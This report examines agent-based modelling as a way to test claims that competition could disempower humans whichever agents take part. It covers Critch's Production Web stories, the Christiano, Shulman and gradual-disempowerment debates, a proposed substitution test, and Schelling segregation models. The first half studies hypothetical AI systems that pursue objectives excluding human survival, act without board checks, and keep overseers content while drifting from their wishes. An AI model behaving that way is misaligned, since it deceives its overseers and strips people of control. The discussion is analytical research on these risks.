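# Agent-based models as tests of agent-agnostic claims about AI risk

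## The claim and how a simulation could test it

An agent-based model is a computer simulation of interactions among many individual agents, which may stand for households, drivers, traders, firms or whole countries. The modeller specifies what each agent can observe, how it chooses and whom it meets, runs the program step by step, and measures the collective result. Biologists and social scientists use such models to study whole systems whose behaviour they think depends on what the individuals in them do.

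Some writers on AI risk hold that competition could make humans lose control of their own economy and institutions, whichever firms, governments or AI systems take part. If they are right, making each AI system well-behaved may not be enough to prevent this. The claim is hard to check against history because nobody can rerun an economy with different participants. In a simulation, a researcher can hold the rules of interaction fixed, replace the participants, and see whether the outcome changes.

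### Individual choices and collective results

The idea that a group can reach an outcome none of its members wanted is much older than concerns about AI. *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (Schelling, 1978) distinguishes how well each person adapts to a social environment from how satisfactory an environment they all create together. For example, everyone in a hall may have the best seat still open, given where the others sit, even if no one likes the overall seating. Economists call a state an equilibrium when no one can do better by changing only their own behavior. Schelling warned that an equilibrium need not be good, since a hanged man's body is also in equilibrium once it stops swinging.

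One of Schelling's examples keeps the people the same and changes their surroundings. Members of a family take short showers so that the hot water lasts, because they care about each other or can at least watch each other. The same people find it much harder to let their lawn go brown so that strangers on the same water main can wash their cars. Schelling concluded that people often blame "human nature" for poor collective results that owe more to social organisation.

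*On the Ecology of Micromotives* (Schelling, 1974) gives a sharper example, a road crossing without signals. Even courteous travellers lost time waiting for one another, and some collided because they wrongly thought their turn had come. Garrett Morgan's traffic lights introduced a new rule of interaction, which helped far more than good manners had. Once people were used to the lights, crossing against the flow was dangerous, so the arrangement largely enforced itself. The lights also could not favour anyone, because they could not recognise anyone.

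Schelling also turned such reasoning into models. In the most famous, the checkerboard model in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1971), two groups sort themselves into separate neighbourhoods through individual choices about where to live. He concluded that one can usually not infer individual motives from aggregate patterns. This is because several different mechanisms can produce the same macro-outcome (the collective result that the researcher measures), a situation social scientists call equifinality.

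A set of slides from the University of Helsinki, *Individual behaviour and aggregate outcomes* (2005), describes a lecture hall whose front rows are empty. Perhaps everyone wants to sit as far from the front as possible. Perhaps the doors are at the back and everyone wants to walk past as few rows as possible. Or perhaps each person sits beside someone who is already there, and the first to arrive takes a seat near the door. An observer who sees only the empty rows cannot tell which of these decision rules the audience followed. The example also illustrates the AI risk writers' claim on a small scale, because the front rows stay empty under any of the three rules.

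### Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes

The AI researcher Andrew Critch named the claim in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), using the term for a process among many agents that tends to play out whichever agents carry out which steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is "robust" because if one walker is briefly distracted, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is "agent-agnostic" because the people at the front choose the path and those at the back follow, but who is at the front may change several times on the way. Critch also observed that to stop one member from reaching the restaurant, it is sometimes easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade that one person.

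He thought something similar might hold for AI. Aligning or shutting down a particular system or company might not avert a disaster, and might even be harder than changing the structure of society. He illustrated the idea with a story, the Production Web, told in several versions that differ in who does what. In each version, competing technology companies sell software that automates skilled work, firms that do not adopt it fall behind, and the automated firms trade more and more with one another. Goods become cheap and plentiful, but human boards and regulators lose track of what the firms are doing. By the time people understand that the firms' objectives do not include human survival, they depend on the firms too heavily to stop them.

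| Version | Whose work the software takes over first | How human institutions lose their grip |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Managers, then engineers | Firms abandon banks for digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail |
| 1b | Engineers, then managers | As in 1a |
| 1c | Managers, then engineers | Banks automate to keep up; governments demand reports, but countries with looser rules boom and stricter ones relent or fall behind |

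All three versions end with the exhaustion of resources that humans need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. On Critch's account, they share a competitive pressure to produce. He described this pressure as a control loop, a feedback that keeps the world on course towards faster production, much as a thermostat keeps a room near its set temperature. The loop rewards faster ways of producing and eliminates slower ones, regardless of whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, or whether new firms replace the banks or the banks automate themselves. Someone who has found the loop can predict the broad direction without knowing these details, and can also look for a place to interfere with it.

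Critch's other main story replaces machines with people more directly. Two countries deter each other by threatening annihilation. In one variant, a machine retaliates automatically when it detects an attack. In the other, human delegates watch the detector under public instructions to retaliate. A false alarm kills everyone in both variants, because replacing the machine with people leaves the policy of meeting threats with threats unchanged.

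He wrote that this view is compatible with thinking about individual agents, just as chemistry and biology are compatible descriptions of the human body. But the two views suggest different remedies. Thinking about individual agents suggests giving every agent strong preferences against human extinction, while thinking about processes suggests reducing the competitive pressure and making the mechanisms of interaction more cooperative. He also did not think that every agent-agnostic process is bad. He endorsed a proposal for market-like competition among regulators, and he pointed to organisations that run dangerous operations very reliably and whose good habits persist whoever is on shift.

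The post ends by calling for technical work. Critch worried that the people who think technically about existential risk from AI hardly overlap with those who think technically about agent-agnostic processes. He described avoiding unsafe processes as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that works out rules under which self-interested agents produce a desired result. He most wanted risk researchers to join the field of multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The post does not mention agent-based models, but they are closely related to multi-agent reinforcement learning and in one respect more convenient, since a modeller can install any decision rule, including a crude or inflexible one that no learning algorithm would arrive at.

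A tool like this is needed because the Production Web is a story whose author chose the ending. Versions 1a to 1c do not compute the result from the firms' behaviour. They show that a reader can imagine the same catastrophe happening by several routes. This is a good way to explain the concept, but it is weak evidence that the process exists.

### Would aligned firms end up in the same place?

Paul Christiano, a researcher on alignment (the problem of getting an AI system to do what the people it works for want), made the most probing criticism in the comments under the post. He accepted that competition makes firms produce and save a great deal, but denied that this settles what happens to the proceeds. He argued that a firm whose AI systems were aligned with its shareholders would also automate, join the network of trades and produce about as efficiently as anyone. He asked at what point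 such a firm would use its resources against the shareholders' interests, and why an aligned chief executive would not explain to the board where things were heading. He also asked why, if food and oxygen were running short, aligned machines would not work as hard to secure them as they do to secure electricity. Christiano concluded that the story depends on misaligned systems, and so is the ordinary alignment problem described differently.

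Critch replied that he had in mind a failure of bargaining between firms. He imagined an automated chief executive that at first checks in regularly with its board. The checks are slow and rivals are doing without them, so the board tells the system to act alone more often, even when the system warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well. Every board makes the same concession and wishes the others would stop. He also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. A nearly aligned system may still be far from safe after very many decisions, just as 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

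Christiano was not persuaded. He thought a system that keeps its board content from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants was a textbook case of misalignment. He also estimated that if everyone else saves 99% of their income and you save 95%, spending the rest on things you value, your share of the economy will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown ten-thousandfold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of saving, the loss is nearer a third, which strengthens his case.) By this estimate, competition does shrink the share of those who spend something on human values, but slowly enough that they can keep doing so. Critch answered that the advantages of neglecting human values early on might be larger than that, or might be small enough at each step to escape regulators but considerable in total. He imagined a culture in which a more ruthless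 business subculture grows up and makes the whole more productive, leaving a rival culture little choice but to let one develop too.

Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, made a different objection. He estimated that the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China account for roughly two-fifths of the world's economy and an even larger share of AI and computing. He argued that their governments already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction, and that honest AI advisers would warn them in time. Critch still put the chance of a race to the bottom between cultures that ends in human extinction this century at 10% or more, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single power.

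Much of this disagreement is about what would have to be swapped. Versions 1a to 1c vary the order of automation and the role of the banks, but in all of them the firms' real objectives are opaque products of training for productive business practice. None includes the firm Christiano asks about, which competes as hard as the rest and then hands the gains to people. Critch's reply describes a mechanism that might make such a firm behave like the others. The mechanism depends on how much speed a board gains by skipping a check, how much the system drifts in the meantime, and how quickly customers and capital move to the faster firm. Both men gave reasons for thinking these quantities large or small, but neither had a model in which to vary them.

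Christiano's story of an AI catastrophe, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), appeared shortly after Critch's, and he described the two as similar in many ways. Christiano presented his as a failure of alignment, whereas Critch attributed much the same sequence of events to a different cause. Schelling's difficulty applies here too, because the aggregate pattern does not identify the mechanism.

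### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make a later and broader form of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), one that does not depend on particular storylines. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well today partly because people control them deliberately, for example through voting and consumer choice, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and payments for labour have stayed near 60% for over a century, so production has had to track what people can do and what they want. If AI systems replace human labour and judgement, production would depend less on people. Firms that keep strict human oversight would lose ground to those that hand over control, and states that live on taxes from AI profits would have less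 reason to represent their citizens. The loss of human influence in one domain would then speed up its loss in others, as when automated companies spend their growing wealth on influencing policy. Kulveit and colleagues say that decision-makers who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". They also hold that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is insufficient, which extends Critch's conclusion to a broader setting.

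In a sociological reply, *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that people do very little in the account of Kulveit and colleagues and in a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He finds that both contain only positive feedback, which reinforces a trend, and omit the negative feedback that would slow it, such as strikes, political movements, regulation and open revolt. He regards the scenarios as technologically deterministic, meaning that in them technology drives society. As examples of resistance he cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, the Swing Riots against threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Hollywood writers who struck in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to take different paths because their institutions differ. He predicts futures that branch, stall or reverse instead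 of one continuous decline.

Jedlička's historical cases support his argument less than they seem to. He concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived, and a defender of Critch could say that people resisted and mechanisation carried on, as one would expect from a robust process. He also admits that he has not turned his mechanisms into a systematic procedure for building scenarios, and that the future might follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest interrupts it. His criticism still matters for modelling, because a simulation whose agents cannot organise and change the rules will show a smooth slide whether or not a real society would allow one.

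### The substitution test

Neither Critch nor his critics specified a measurement that would settle their disagreement. The substitution test, formulated for this report, is one such measurement. It replaces the agents' decision rules, keeps the structure fixed, and measures how much the macro-outcome changes.

Let S be the structure of a model: everything in it apart from the agents' own behaviour, such as who meets whom, the payoffs, the market rules, and how agents enter and leave. Let A be the decision rule, whatever turns an agent's situation into an action, be it a formula, a learning algorithm or a language model. Where agents follow different rules, A stands for the starting mixture. Let Y be the macro-outcome. Chance enters as well, through the agents' starting positions or the order in which they act, so one choice of S and A yields a spread of results over many runs. Write this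 distribution as P(Y | S, A). An agent-agnostic claim then holds for a structure S over a class C of decision rules if

d( P(Y | S, A), P(Y | S, A′) ) ≤ δ for all A and A′ in C,

where d is some measure of the distance between two distributions (the difference between their averages will often do) and δ is a tolerance that the researcher fixes beforehand. Suppose that Y is the share of firms which still take costly safety precautions after 500 rounds of competition, and that δ is ten percentage points. If every rule in C leaves an average share between 4% and 7%, the claim holds over C. One rule in C that leaves 60% is enough to refute it.

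The result means nothing until the researcher specifies C, the class of rules the claim covers. If C includes every conceivable rule, the claim is false for almost any process. For example, a group will not walk to a restaurant if its members follow a rule of never moving. If C is very narrow, the claim is trivially true, because exchanging the positions of identical agents changes nothing but their names. The informative classes lie between these extremes, and the disagreement between Critch and Christiano is largely about where. The claim may well hold if C contains only firms trained for productivity. Christiano asks whether it still holds when C also contains firms that save nearly as much as their rivals and spend the rest on their human owners. A test of his question would measure what people receive, since he already grants that everyone automates.

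Insensitivity also depends on both the class of rules and the structure in which agents follow them. If the doors of the Helsinki lecture hall were at the front instead of the back, people who dislike the front would still crowd the last rows, but people who minimise their walk would fill the first rows, as would people who sit beside the earliest arrivals. The three rules produce the same seating pattern only when the doors are at the back. A modeller who tests only one structure may therefore report a result as a general law when it depends on that structure.

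The modeller chooses what counts as structure, and that choice can decide the answer in advance. Shulman's governments are agents who can rewrite the rules of competition, and Jedlička's strikers and movements try to do the same. A modeller who builds weak regulators into S has assumed the outcome that Critch's version 1c was meant to explain. If regulators are treated as agents instead, it must be possible to swap their decision rules as well as those of the firms.

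A class can pass for two different reasons. The situation may leave every agent with the same best move, so that different rules lead to the same action. Or agents may keep acting differently while competition removes the ones who differ, as in the claim that those who resist will be displaced. A researcher can separate these by switching off exit and replacement, so that unprofitable agents stay in the model. If the outcome now varies with the rule, selection had made the outcomes the same, and the question becomes how strong selection is, as it was when Christiano compared 95% with 99%.

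Robustness in Critch's sense means recovery after a disturbance, and it needs a separate test. The researcher lets the model settle, disturbs it (by removing some agents, say, or forcing a tenth of them to behave differently for a while), then stops interfering and records whether Y returns to its earlier range and how long that takes. A process can pass either test and fail the other. In the lecture hall, all three rules leave the front rows empty, but if people never change seats once they have sat down, five people whom the lecturer moves forward will stay there. When one person chooses the destination for a group walk, the group recovers from distractions because stragglers catch up, but a leader with different tastes would take it somewhere else. Modellers also use the term "robustness analysis" for checking whether a result survives changes to a model's assumptions. The substitution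 test is a special case in which only the decision rules change.

The remaining requirement comes from Critch's practical advice that changing the structure may achieve more than correcting particular agents. If a model supports him, changing S should move Y more than changing one agent's rule does. This guards against a model passing only because nothing in it can move Y, for example because the program caps Y or the measure is too coarse to register a difference. At Schelling's crossing, installing traffic lights would change the delays much more than adding one polite driver would.

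Replacing one agent in a population of a thousand seldom matters, so for a fair comparison the researcher should also replace a tenth of the agents, then half, then all of them, and report the point at which Y no longer holds. Structural changes also vary in size, and a large enough tax or ban will change almost any outcome. Since a changed payoff and a changed agent have no common unit, it is probably least arbitrary to vary both over a range and publish all the results, so that readers can judge which changes a real government or company could bring about.

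## Schelling's segregation model and what has been proved about it

Schelling's segregation model is a good first case for the substitution test because it is simple enough to run with coins on graph paper and mathematicians have proved theorems about several versions of it. A proof can cover every decision rule in a class, not only the ones someone has simulated.

### Two checkerboards

Schelling set out two models of how people's choices about their neighbours can separate two groups in *Models of Segregation* (1969), a RAND Corporation memorandum. He published a short version in an economics journal the same year and the full one in the *Journal of Mathematical Sociology* in 1971. In 1978 he shortened it again for a chapter of *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*, leaving out the model in which people live along a line, which was the first that mathematicians solved.

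Schelling wanted to isolate one mechanism, so he left out organised discrimination and the sorting of rich from poor. He acknowledged that the mechanism he studied might be the least important of the three. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an online notebook entry, calls the model beautiful but says it has "absolutely nothing to do with" the origins of racial segregation in America.

James Sakoda, a social psychologist, put the idea on a checkerboard before Schelling did. His model appeared in the journal's first issue, one before Schelling's. *Thomas C. Schelling and James M. Sakoda* (Hegselmann, 2017) traces it to an appendix of Sakoda's 1949 doctoral thesis on Minidoka, one of the camps in which the United States held people of Japanese ancestry during the Second World War. Sakoda did his research on the camps as a detainee himself.

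On Sakoda's board, six squares and six crosses each have an attitude towards their own group and another towards the other group, written as positive, neutral or negative numbers. Each piece in turn moves to the nearby position with the highest total of attitudes, with close neighbours counting for more than distant ones. Sakoda tried several sets of attitudes. In one run the pieces liked their own group and disliked the other, and in another they disliked the other group but were indifferent to their own. Both runs ended with the groups in much the same separate clusters, though the clusters formed in different ways.

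Hegselmann showed that Schelling's model is, in a qualified sense, a special case of Sakoda's. Getting from Sakoda's model to Schelling's requires counting only the eight adjacent squares and letting each piece settle for a good enough position instead of the best one. Google Scholar lists two citations of Sakoda's article from its first ten years, while Schelling's became the most cited article in the journal's history.

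### The checkerboard, step by step

Schelling took a board of 13 rows and 16 columns and scattered 138 counters of two types over it at random, leaving about a third of the squares empty. A counter's neighbours are the counters on the eight squares around it. In his main example, a counter is content if at least half of its neighbours are of its own type. At the start, 43 counters were not content. Each in turn moved to the nearest empty square where it would be content, counting horizontal and vertical steps. A move can make both old and new neighbours discontented, so some counters that were content at first have to move later. The run stops when every counter is content. Schelling gave no rule for choosing between equally near squares, or for a counter that can find no suitable square. Hegselmann breaks ties by lottery and leaves a counter where it is if no square is suitable.

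Schelling measured segregation by the average share of a counter's neighbours that were of its own type. This share rose from 53% to about 83% for one type and from 46% to about 80% for the other. The number of counters with no neighbour of the other type rose from 13 to 54. In that run he moved the discontented counters in order from the centre of the board outwards. When he started from the upper left corner instead, two-thirds of the counters ended up with no neighbour of the other type. The order of moves is part of the model's structure, so changing the structure here changed the degree of segregation, though both boards were plainly segregated.

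He also varied the counters' preferences. When the rule required about a third of a counter's neighbours to be like it, like neighbours outnumbered the others by less than 1.5 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 or more when it required half. When the rule required three like neighbours in the eight surrounding squares, whatever filled the rest, the board became about as segregated as when it required half. When he added an upper limit on like neighbours, to represent a preference for some neighbours of the other type, the board took many more moves to settle, the smaller group spread out in lines instead of clusters, and patches of empty squares opened up. So segregation on the checkerboard persisted under some changes in preferences but not others. Schelling did all this by hand on a few small boards and offered the results as hypotheses, which later researchers tested on computers.

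### The tipping model

The 1971 paper also contains a model with no map, only a single neighbourhood whose boundary everyone recognises. Everyone would like to live there, but each person has a limit on how many members of the other group they will accept for each member of their own. People leave when the ratio exceeds their limit, the least tolerant first, and people outside move in when the ratio suits them, the most tolerant first. Everyone knows the present ratio and nobody tries to forecast it.

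Schelling supposed that there are 100 whites and 50 blacks, and that in each group the limits fall in a straight line from 2 to 0. If W whites live in the area, they are the W most tolerant, and the least tolerant of them accepts 2(1 − W/100) blacks per white. All the whites are therefore content as long as

B ≤ 2W(1 − W/100),

where B is the number of black residents. By the same reasoning, all the black residents are content as long as

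W ≤ 2B(1 − B/50).

Suppose an area starts with 30 whites and 25 blacks. Thirty whites will accept up to 2 × 30 × 0.7 = 42 blacks, so all of them are content and more whites move in. Twenty-five blacks will accept only 2 × 25 × 0.5 = 25 whites, and there are already 30. At 1.2 whites per black, only 20 of the 25 blacks have a high enough limit, so five leave. The ratio then rises to 1.5, which only 12 of the remaining 20 accept. When the other eight leave, the ratio reaches 2.5, which is above anyone's limit, so the last 12 leave too. Incoming whites speed this up. With no black residents left, even the least tolerant white will live there, and the area ends up with 100 whites.

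Some mixtures, such as 25 whites and 25 blacks, would satisfy everyone living there. But whites outside the area would still want to move in, and 25 is the largest number of whites that any group of black residents will accept. When the 26th white arrives, black residents start to leave, and each departure makes the ratio worse for those who stay. The area can also tip the other way. If it starts with 5 whites and 25 blacks, there are five blacks per white, more than any white accepts, so the whites leave and the area ends up with 50 blacks. The outcome therefore depends on who was there at the start, even when the people and rules are the same.

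Schelling then tried a cap on entry. He made everyone more tolerant, with limits that fall from 5 to 0, so a 5 replaces the first 2 in each formula. With 100 whites and 50 blacks, there is still no stable mixture without a cap, but a mixture lasts if no more than 40 whites may live in the area. The 40 whites would accept 120 black residents, and 40 black residents would accept 5 × 40 × 0.2 = 40 whites, so the area settles at 40 of each. If fewer than ten black residents are present at the start, they leave. Schelling thought that with the lower limits of the worked example he would have to cap both groups. The formulas do allow a cap on whites alone, but only from 22 to 24. With a cap of 24, for example, 30 black residents can stay.

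The cap changes the structure but not anyone's tastes. Schelling pointed out, however, that it has the same effect as if the 60 excluded whites had no tolerance for black neighbours. A modeller could therefore get the same stable mixture by leaving entry free and making the less tolerant majority of whites even less tolerant. Greater tolerance does not always make a mixture more likely, and in this model replacing enough of the agents can sometimes have the same effect as changing the structure.

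Tolerance can also decide the outcome without any cap. If the two groups are equal in size and their limits fall in a straight line to 0, a stable mixture is possible only if the most tolerant people accept a ratio above 3. With 100 people in each group, the area can settle at 80 of each if the limits start at 5, but it always ends up with one group if they start at 2. The tipping model therefore fails the substitution test over all straight-line limits. If Y is whether a mixture survives, the model passes over the limits that start below 3.

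Schelling added that the same formulas fit people who prefer mixed neighbourhoods, if each person's limit is the point at which being outnumbered outweighs that preference. The area then still ends up all white, even though everyone likes integration. This is not a substitution in this report's sense, because the two kinds of people have different motives but move in and out at the same ratios, so they follow the same decision rule.

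### Proofs that allow for mistakes

The spatial model can stop in a huge number of patterns, because it stops whenever nobody wants to move. This makes it hard to prove where a run will end. Early theorists avoided this problem by assuming that residents occasionally make the mistake of moving somewhere that leaves them worse off. The process then never stops permanently, so theorists can ask which patterns it occupies in the very long run. A pattern is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time the process spends there does not shrink to zero as these mistakes become arbitrarily rare.

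Zhang (2004) credits the economist Peyton Young with first seeing, in a 1998 book, that this theory could be applied to Schelling's model. Brandt, Immorlica and colleagues (2012) summarise Young's version in *An Analysis of One-Dimensional Schelling Segregation*. Residents live in a ring, and each is content if at least one of their two adjacent neighbours is of their own type. At each step, two residents are chosen at random, and they always trade places if both will be content afterwards. There is also a small probability that they make a trade that harms one of them, and a smaller probability that they make one that harms both. Young proved that as these probabilities shrink towards zero, the process spends almost all its time in total segregation, with each type filling one unbroken arc of the ring.

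This happens because arcs disappear more easily than they form. Someone at the end of one arc can move to the end of another arc of the same type and still be content, so a short arc can shrink and disappear without any mistakes. A new arc forms only when someone makes the mistake of settling between two neighbours of the other type.

Zhang developed the method in several papers between 2004 and 2011 and extended the result to a grid, where the stochastically stable patterns are those with the shortest border between the two types. Barmpalias, Elwes and Lewis-Pye (2013) report in *Digital morphogenesis via Schelling segregation* that Zhang also derived segregation in variants where residents actively prefer integration. This comes closest of the proofs to an agent-agnostic result, because residents with very different attitudes to integration end up in the same long-run pattern.

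Total segregation may take too long to arrive to matter, though. Immorlica, Kleinberg and colleagues (2015), in *Exponential Segregation in a Two-Dimensional Schelling Model with Tolerant Individuals*, point out that the process quickly reaches moderately segregated patterns and then tends to stay in them for an exponentially large number of steps before total segregation takes over. They add that the neat geometry of total segregation does not look like a real city. They also cite a proof by Bhakta, Miracle and Randall that a related process moves slowly towards a state in which nearly every site has the same colour when mistakes are rare, but quickly becomes well mixed when they are frequent. How often residents make mistakes is part of their decision rule, so total segregation in the long run holds only for residents who rarely make them.

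### Proofs without mistakes

Brandt and colleagues proved the first theorem about a version in which residents never accept a worse place. They put n residents in a ring and give each one of two types at random, with equal probability. A resident's neighbourhood is the resident and the w nearest people on each side, 2w + 1 people in all, and a resident is content if at least half of the neighbourhood is of their type. At each step, two randomly chosen residents swap places if both are discontented and their types differ. When n is large, the process almost certainly stops, and the average run of neighbours of one type is then at most proportional to w², regardless of n.

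The proof turns on what Brandt and colleagues call a firewall, a run of at least w + 1 people of the same type. Everyone in it has at least w like neighbours, which makes w + 1 people of their type out of 2w + 1 when they count themselves. That is more than half, so nobody in a firewall ever leaves. Any stretch of 6w people has a chance of at least about 1/w of producing a firewall of a given type. Someone walking along the ring therefore has to pass about w such stretches, or some w² people, before meeting a firewall that blocks the spread of the other type. (Later work brought the bound down from w² to w.)

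Young's ring separates completely in the long run, whereas Brandt and colleagues' ring stops changing while its runs of same-type residents are still short. Brandt and colleagues attribute the difference partly to their residents never making moves that harm them. A very small change in the decision rule, from almost never making a mistake to never making one, can therefore lead to a very different large-scale outcome if the researcher waits long enough before measuring it.

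Barmpalias and colleagues kept the ring and the swaps but varied τ, the share of like neighbours that residents demand. Their results hold when w is large and n is much larger than w.

| Share of own type demanded (τ) | Result on the ring |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.353 | Hardly anyone ever moves, and runs stay short |
| Between about 0.353 and 0.5 | Typical runs are exponentially long in w |
| Exactly 0.5 | Runs are at most proportional to w² (the theorem of Brandt and colleagues) |
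| Above 0.5 | Complete segregation is almost certain |

More demanding residents can end up less segregated. In a simulation with w = 60, each resident looks at 121 people, including themselves. Residents who demand 46 of their own type form far longer runs than residents who demand 61.

When τ is a little below one half, almost everyone is content with the random arrangement, and the few discontented people live far apart. When they leave, their neighbourhood becomes more uniform, which makes the next few people discontented. Each uniform patch grows until it meets a patch of the other type, and because the starting points are far apart, the patches grow long. A higher τ creates more starting points, so the patches meet sooner.

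The figure of about 0.353 is the value at which discontented residents are as rare in the random arrangement as stretches of w + 1 people that already contain enough of one type for those people never to leave. Below this value, these stretches are more common than discontented residents and halt any change almost immediately. Above it, discontented residents are more common and the change spreads.

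Immorlica and colleagues proved a similar result for a grid, which is closer to the layout of a city. Their grid wraps around at the edges, and a neighbourhood is a square of side 2w + 1. A discontented resident chosen at random changes colour, as if they had left town and someone of the other type had moved in, rather than swapping places with another resident. Residents want at least a fraction τ = (1 − ε)/2 of their neighbourhood to share their colour, which is slightly less than half because ε is small. When the process stops, the expected radius of the largest one-colour square around a random site is at least e^(cε²w²), where c is a positive constant.

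Here too, most discontented residents cause only a handful of changes nearby before everyone is content again. Large regions grow from the much rarer places where one colour has a slightly bigger initial majority. To prove that such a region usually reaches a given site before an opposing region does, Immorlica and colleagues compared its growth with mathematical models of how an infection spreads through a lattice. Halving ε divides the exponent by four, so the regions become smaller as the demand approaches one half. Barmpalias and colleagues had already proved that on a grid of this kind almost nobody changes colour if both groups demand less than a quarter. On the grid, as on the ring, residents who demand a little less than half can therefore end up more segregated than either more or less demanding residents.

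### How wide the classes are

These theorems cover every case that meets their conditions. On the ring, the result holds for every τ between 0.353 and 0.5 if w and n are large enough, whereas simulations of a thousand values could still miss an exception. In the substitution test, C is the set of rules "move if less than a share τ of your neighbourhood is like you", for every τ in that range. Y must be a coarse measure, such as whether run length grows exponentially with w, because runs get shorter as τ rises and a test of their average length with a tight tolerance would fail. If C also includes τ = 0.3, the claim is false even for the coarse measure.

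C is very small in other respects. Every resident on the ring has the same threshold. When Barmpalias and colleagues gave the two types different thresholds on the grid, one colour took over almost everywhere in the cases they could solve, instead of both colours forming large regions. Residents see only the types of their neighbours and react to the present arrangement, without predicting what others will do next. The theorems also give no figure for how large w has to be. The simulation with w = 60 and 100,000 residents shows all four kinds of result, but few people consider their 120 nearest neighbours when choosing a home.

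Barmpalias and colleagues also studied a ring whose discontented residents change type instead of swapping places. For τ at or below one half, they proved the same results as for swapping. Above one half, swapping leaves one arc of each type, because the numbers of each cannot change. When residents change type instead, one type disappears.

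## Simulations that change the residents' rules

Schelling left some details of his checkerboard model open, such as how far a discontented resident looks for a new home, and programmers have settled them in many different ways. Each difference in how residents choose is a substitution, so these simulations are a large set of substitution tests, though hardly anyone designed them for that purpose. Simulations can also handle rules that are too awkward for proofs.

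### Fifty-four ways of moving house

Boke, Sorochkin and colleagues (2026), in *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience*, compared the variants systematically. Their city is a grid of about 10,000 sites, on which two groups of equal size start at random. Residents count everyone within ten grid units as a neighbour, an area of more than 300 sites, and become discontented if too few neighbours are of their own type. The variants differ in what discontented residents do next:

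- They search the nearest sites first, or anywhere at random, or anywhere with a bias towards nearby sites.
- They accept any vacancy, or only one that satisfies them, or any that improves on their present home.
- They give up after inspecting one site, or after a large number, or never.
- A site holds either one resident or any number.

The options combine into 54 variants (3 × 3 × 3 × 2). Only the last factor belongs to the structure, so the study in effect runs 27 decision rules in each of two structures.

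For every variant, Boke and colleagues varied the share of occupied sites and the threshold, the share of like neighbours that residents demand. They plotted the final degree of segregation against both in a phase diagram, a map whose borders mark abrupt changes of outcome. In 14 variants, the city stays mixed at low thresholds and segregates above some value between about 0.35 and 0.5, the result that made Schelling's model famous. Another 20 variants have a second border, somewhere between 0.5 and 0.8, above which the city ends up mixed even though residents demand more neighbours of their own type. In ten variants, the city is mixed at every threshold. The remaining ten all have the bias towards nearby sites, and which of these patterns they show depends on how far residents tend to look.

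The second border also appears in an earlier model. Gauvin, Vannimenus and Nadal (2009), in *Phase diagram of a Schelling segregation model*, found that very intolerant residents leave a city frozen, moderately tolerant ones segregate it, and very tolerant ones leave it mixed.

Boke and colleagues explain each kind of failure differently. Residents who take any vacancy fail to segregate at high thresholds because nearly all of them are discontented and keep moving, so the few who land among their own type soon lose those neighbours.

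Residents who accept only a satisfactory home have the opposite problem, since at high thresholds they cannot move. When half the sites are occupied, a resident has about 157 neighbours. In a random city, the share of like neighbours then averages one half, with a standard deviation of about four percentage points. A site where 70% of the neighbours are of one type is five standard deviations from the average, so a grid of 10,000 sites almost certainly has none. Everyone is unhappy, nobody can find a home they would accept, and the city stays as mixed as it began.

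The cascade is weaker when residents search nearby sites first, because the nearest vacancy shares most of its neighbours with the resident's present home, so moving there changes little for anyone. These residents begin to segregate at a threshold of about 0.45, compared with 0.35 for those who search at random. If they also take any vacancy, or inspect only one site, the segregated region disappears from the diagram. Schelling's residents searched nearby first too, but his version segregates from a threshold of about 0.3 because they had only eight neighbours. The nearest vacancy was therefore usually in a different neighbourhood, and chance produced more lopsided neighbourhoods from which a cascade could start.

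The second border disappears if residents will move to a better home that still falls short of their threshold. Boke and colleagues gave an unsatisfactory home a value of q/th instead of zero, where q is its share of like neighbours and th is the threshold. Someone who demands 80% will now exchange a home with 50% for one with 55%, which makes the new neighbourhood a little more attractive to others of the same type. Judging by the descriptions of the variants, all 14 that show Schelling's single border have residents who accept any improvement. The only variants with such residents that do not show it are those in which residents inspect a single site and favour nearby ones.

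Boke and colleagues call the all-or-nothing valuation pathological at high thresholds. This is a reasonable view of what Schelling meant to study, but a less convincing account of how people move. Moving is expensive, and a household that moves only when it finds a place it really wants behaves much like the residents who never move.

All these cities start out mixed, but *Combining segregation and integration* (2014) also covers cities that start out divided. If contented residents never move, a random city stays mixed when residents demand up to 7 like neighbours out of 24, and segregates when they demand 9 or more. A fully segregated city stays segregated whatever they demand. So residents tolerant enough to keep a mixed city mixed will not undo a division created by something else, such as a discriminatory law. Zhang pointed out that to reverse segregation, somebody must first move in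 among neighbours who are nearly all from the other group, and that perhaps nobody will, even if everyone likes the idea of an even mixture.

### The dispute over thresholds

The thresholds were the subject of a longer argument. In *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change*, which won three prizes, Bruch and Mare (2006) claimed that high segregation occurs only when residents have a threshold. If residents respond to every small change in a neighbourhood's composition, they argued, their preferences alone do not segregate the city. They also had survey data in which people's ratings of imaginary neighbourhoods changed gradually with racial composition. If they were right, Schelling's result would depend on a detail of the decision rule that does not hold for real people.

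In their model, a mover chooses home j from the available homes with probability

p(j) = e^(βF(x_j)) / Σ_k e^(βF(x_k)),

where x_j is the share of the mover's own group around home j, F is the value the mover puts on that share, and β is the weight of this preference relative to chance. With a threshold, F is 1 if the share is at least one half and 0 otherwise. With a linear preference, F is simply the share. When β is 0, people move at random, and as β grows they choose the best home more and more reliably.

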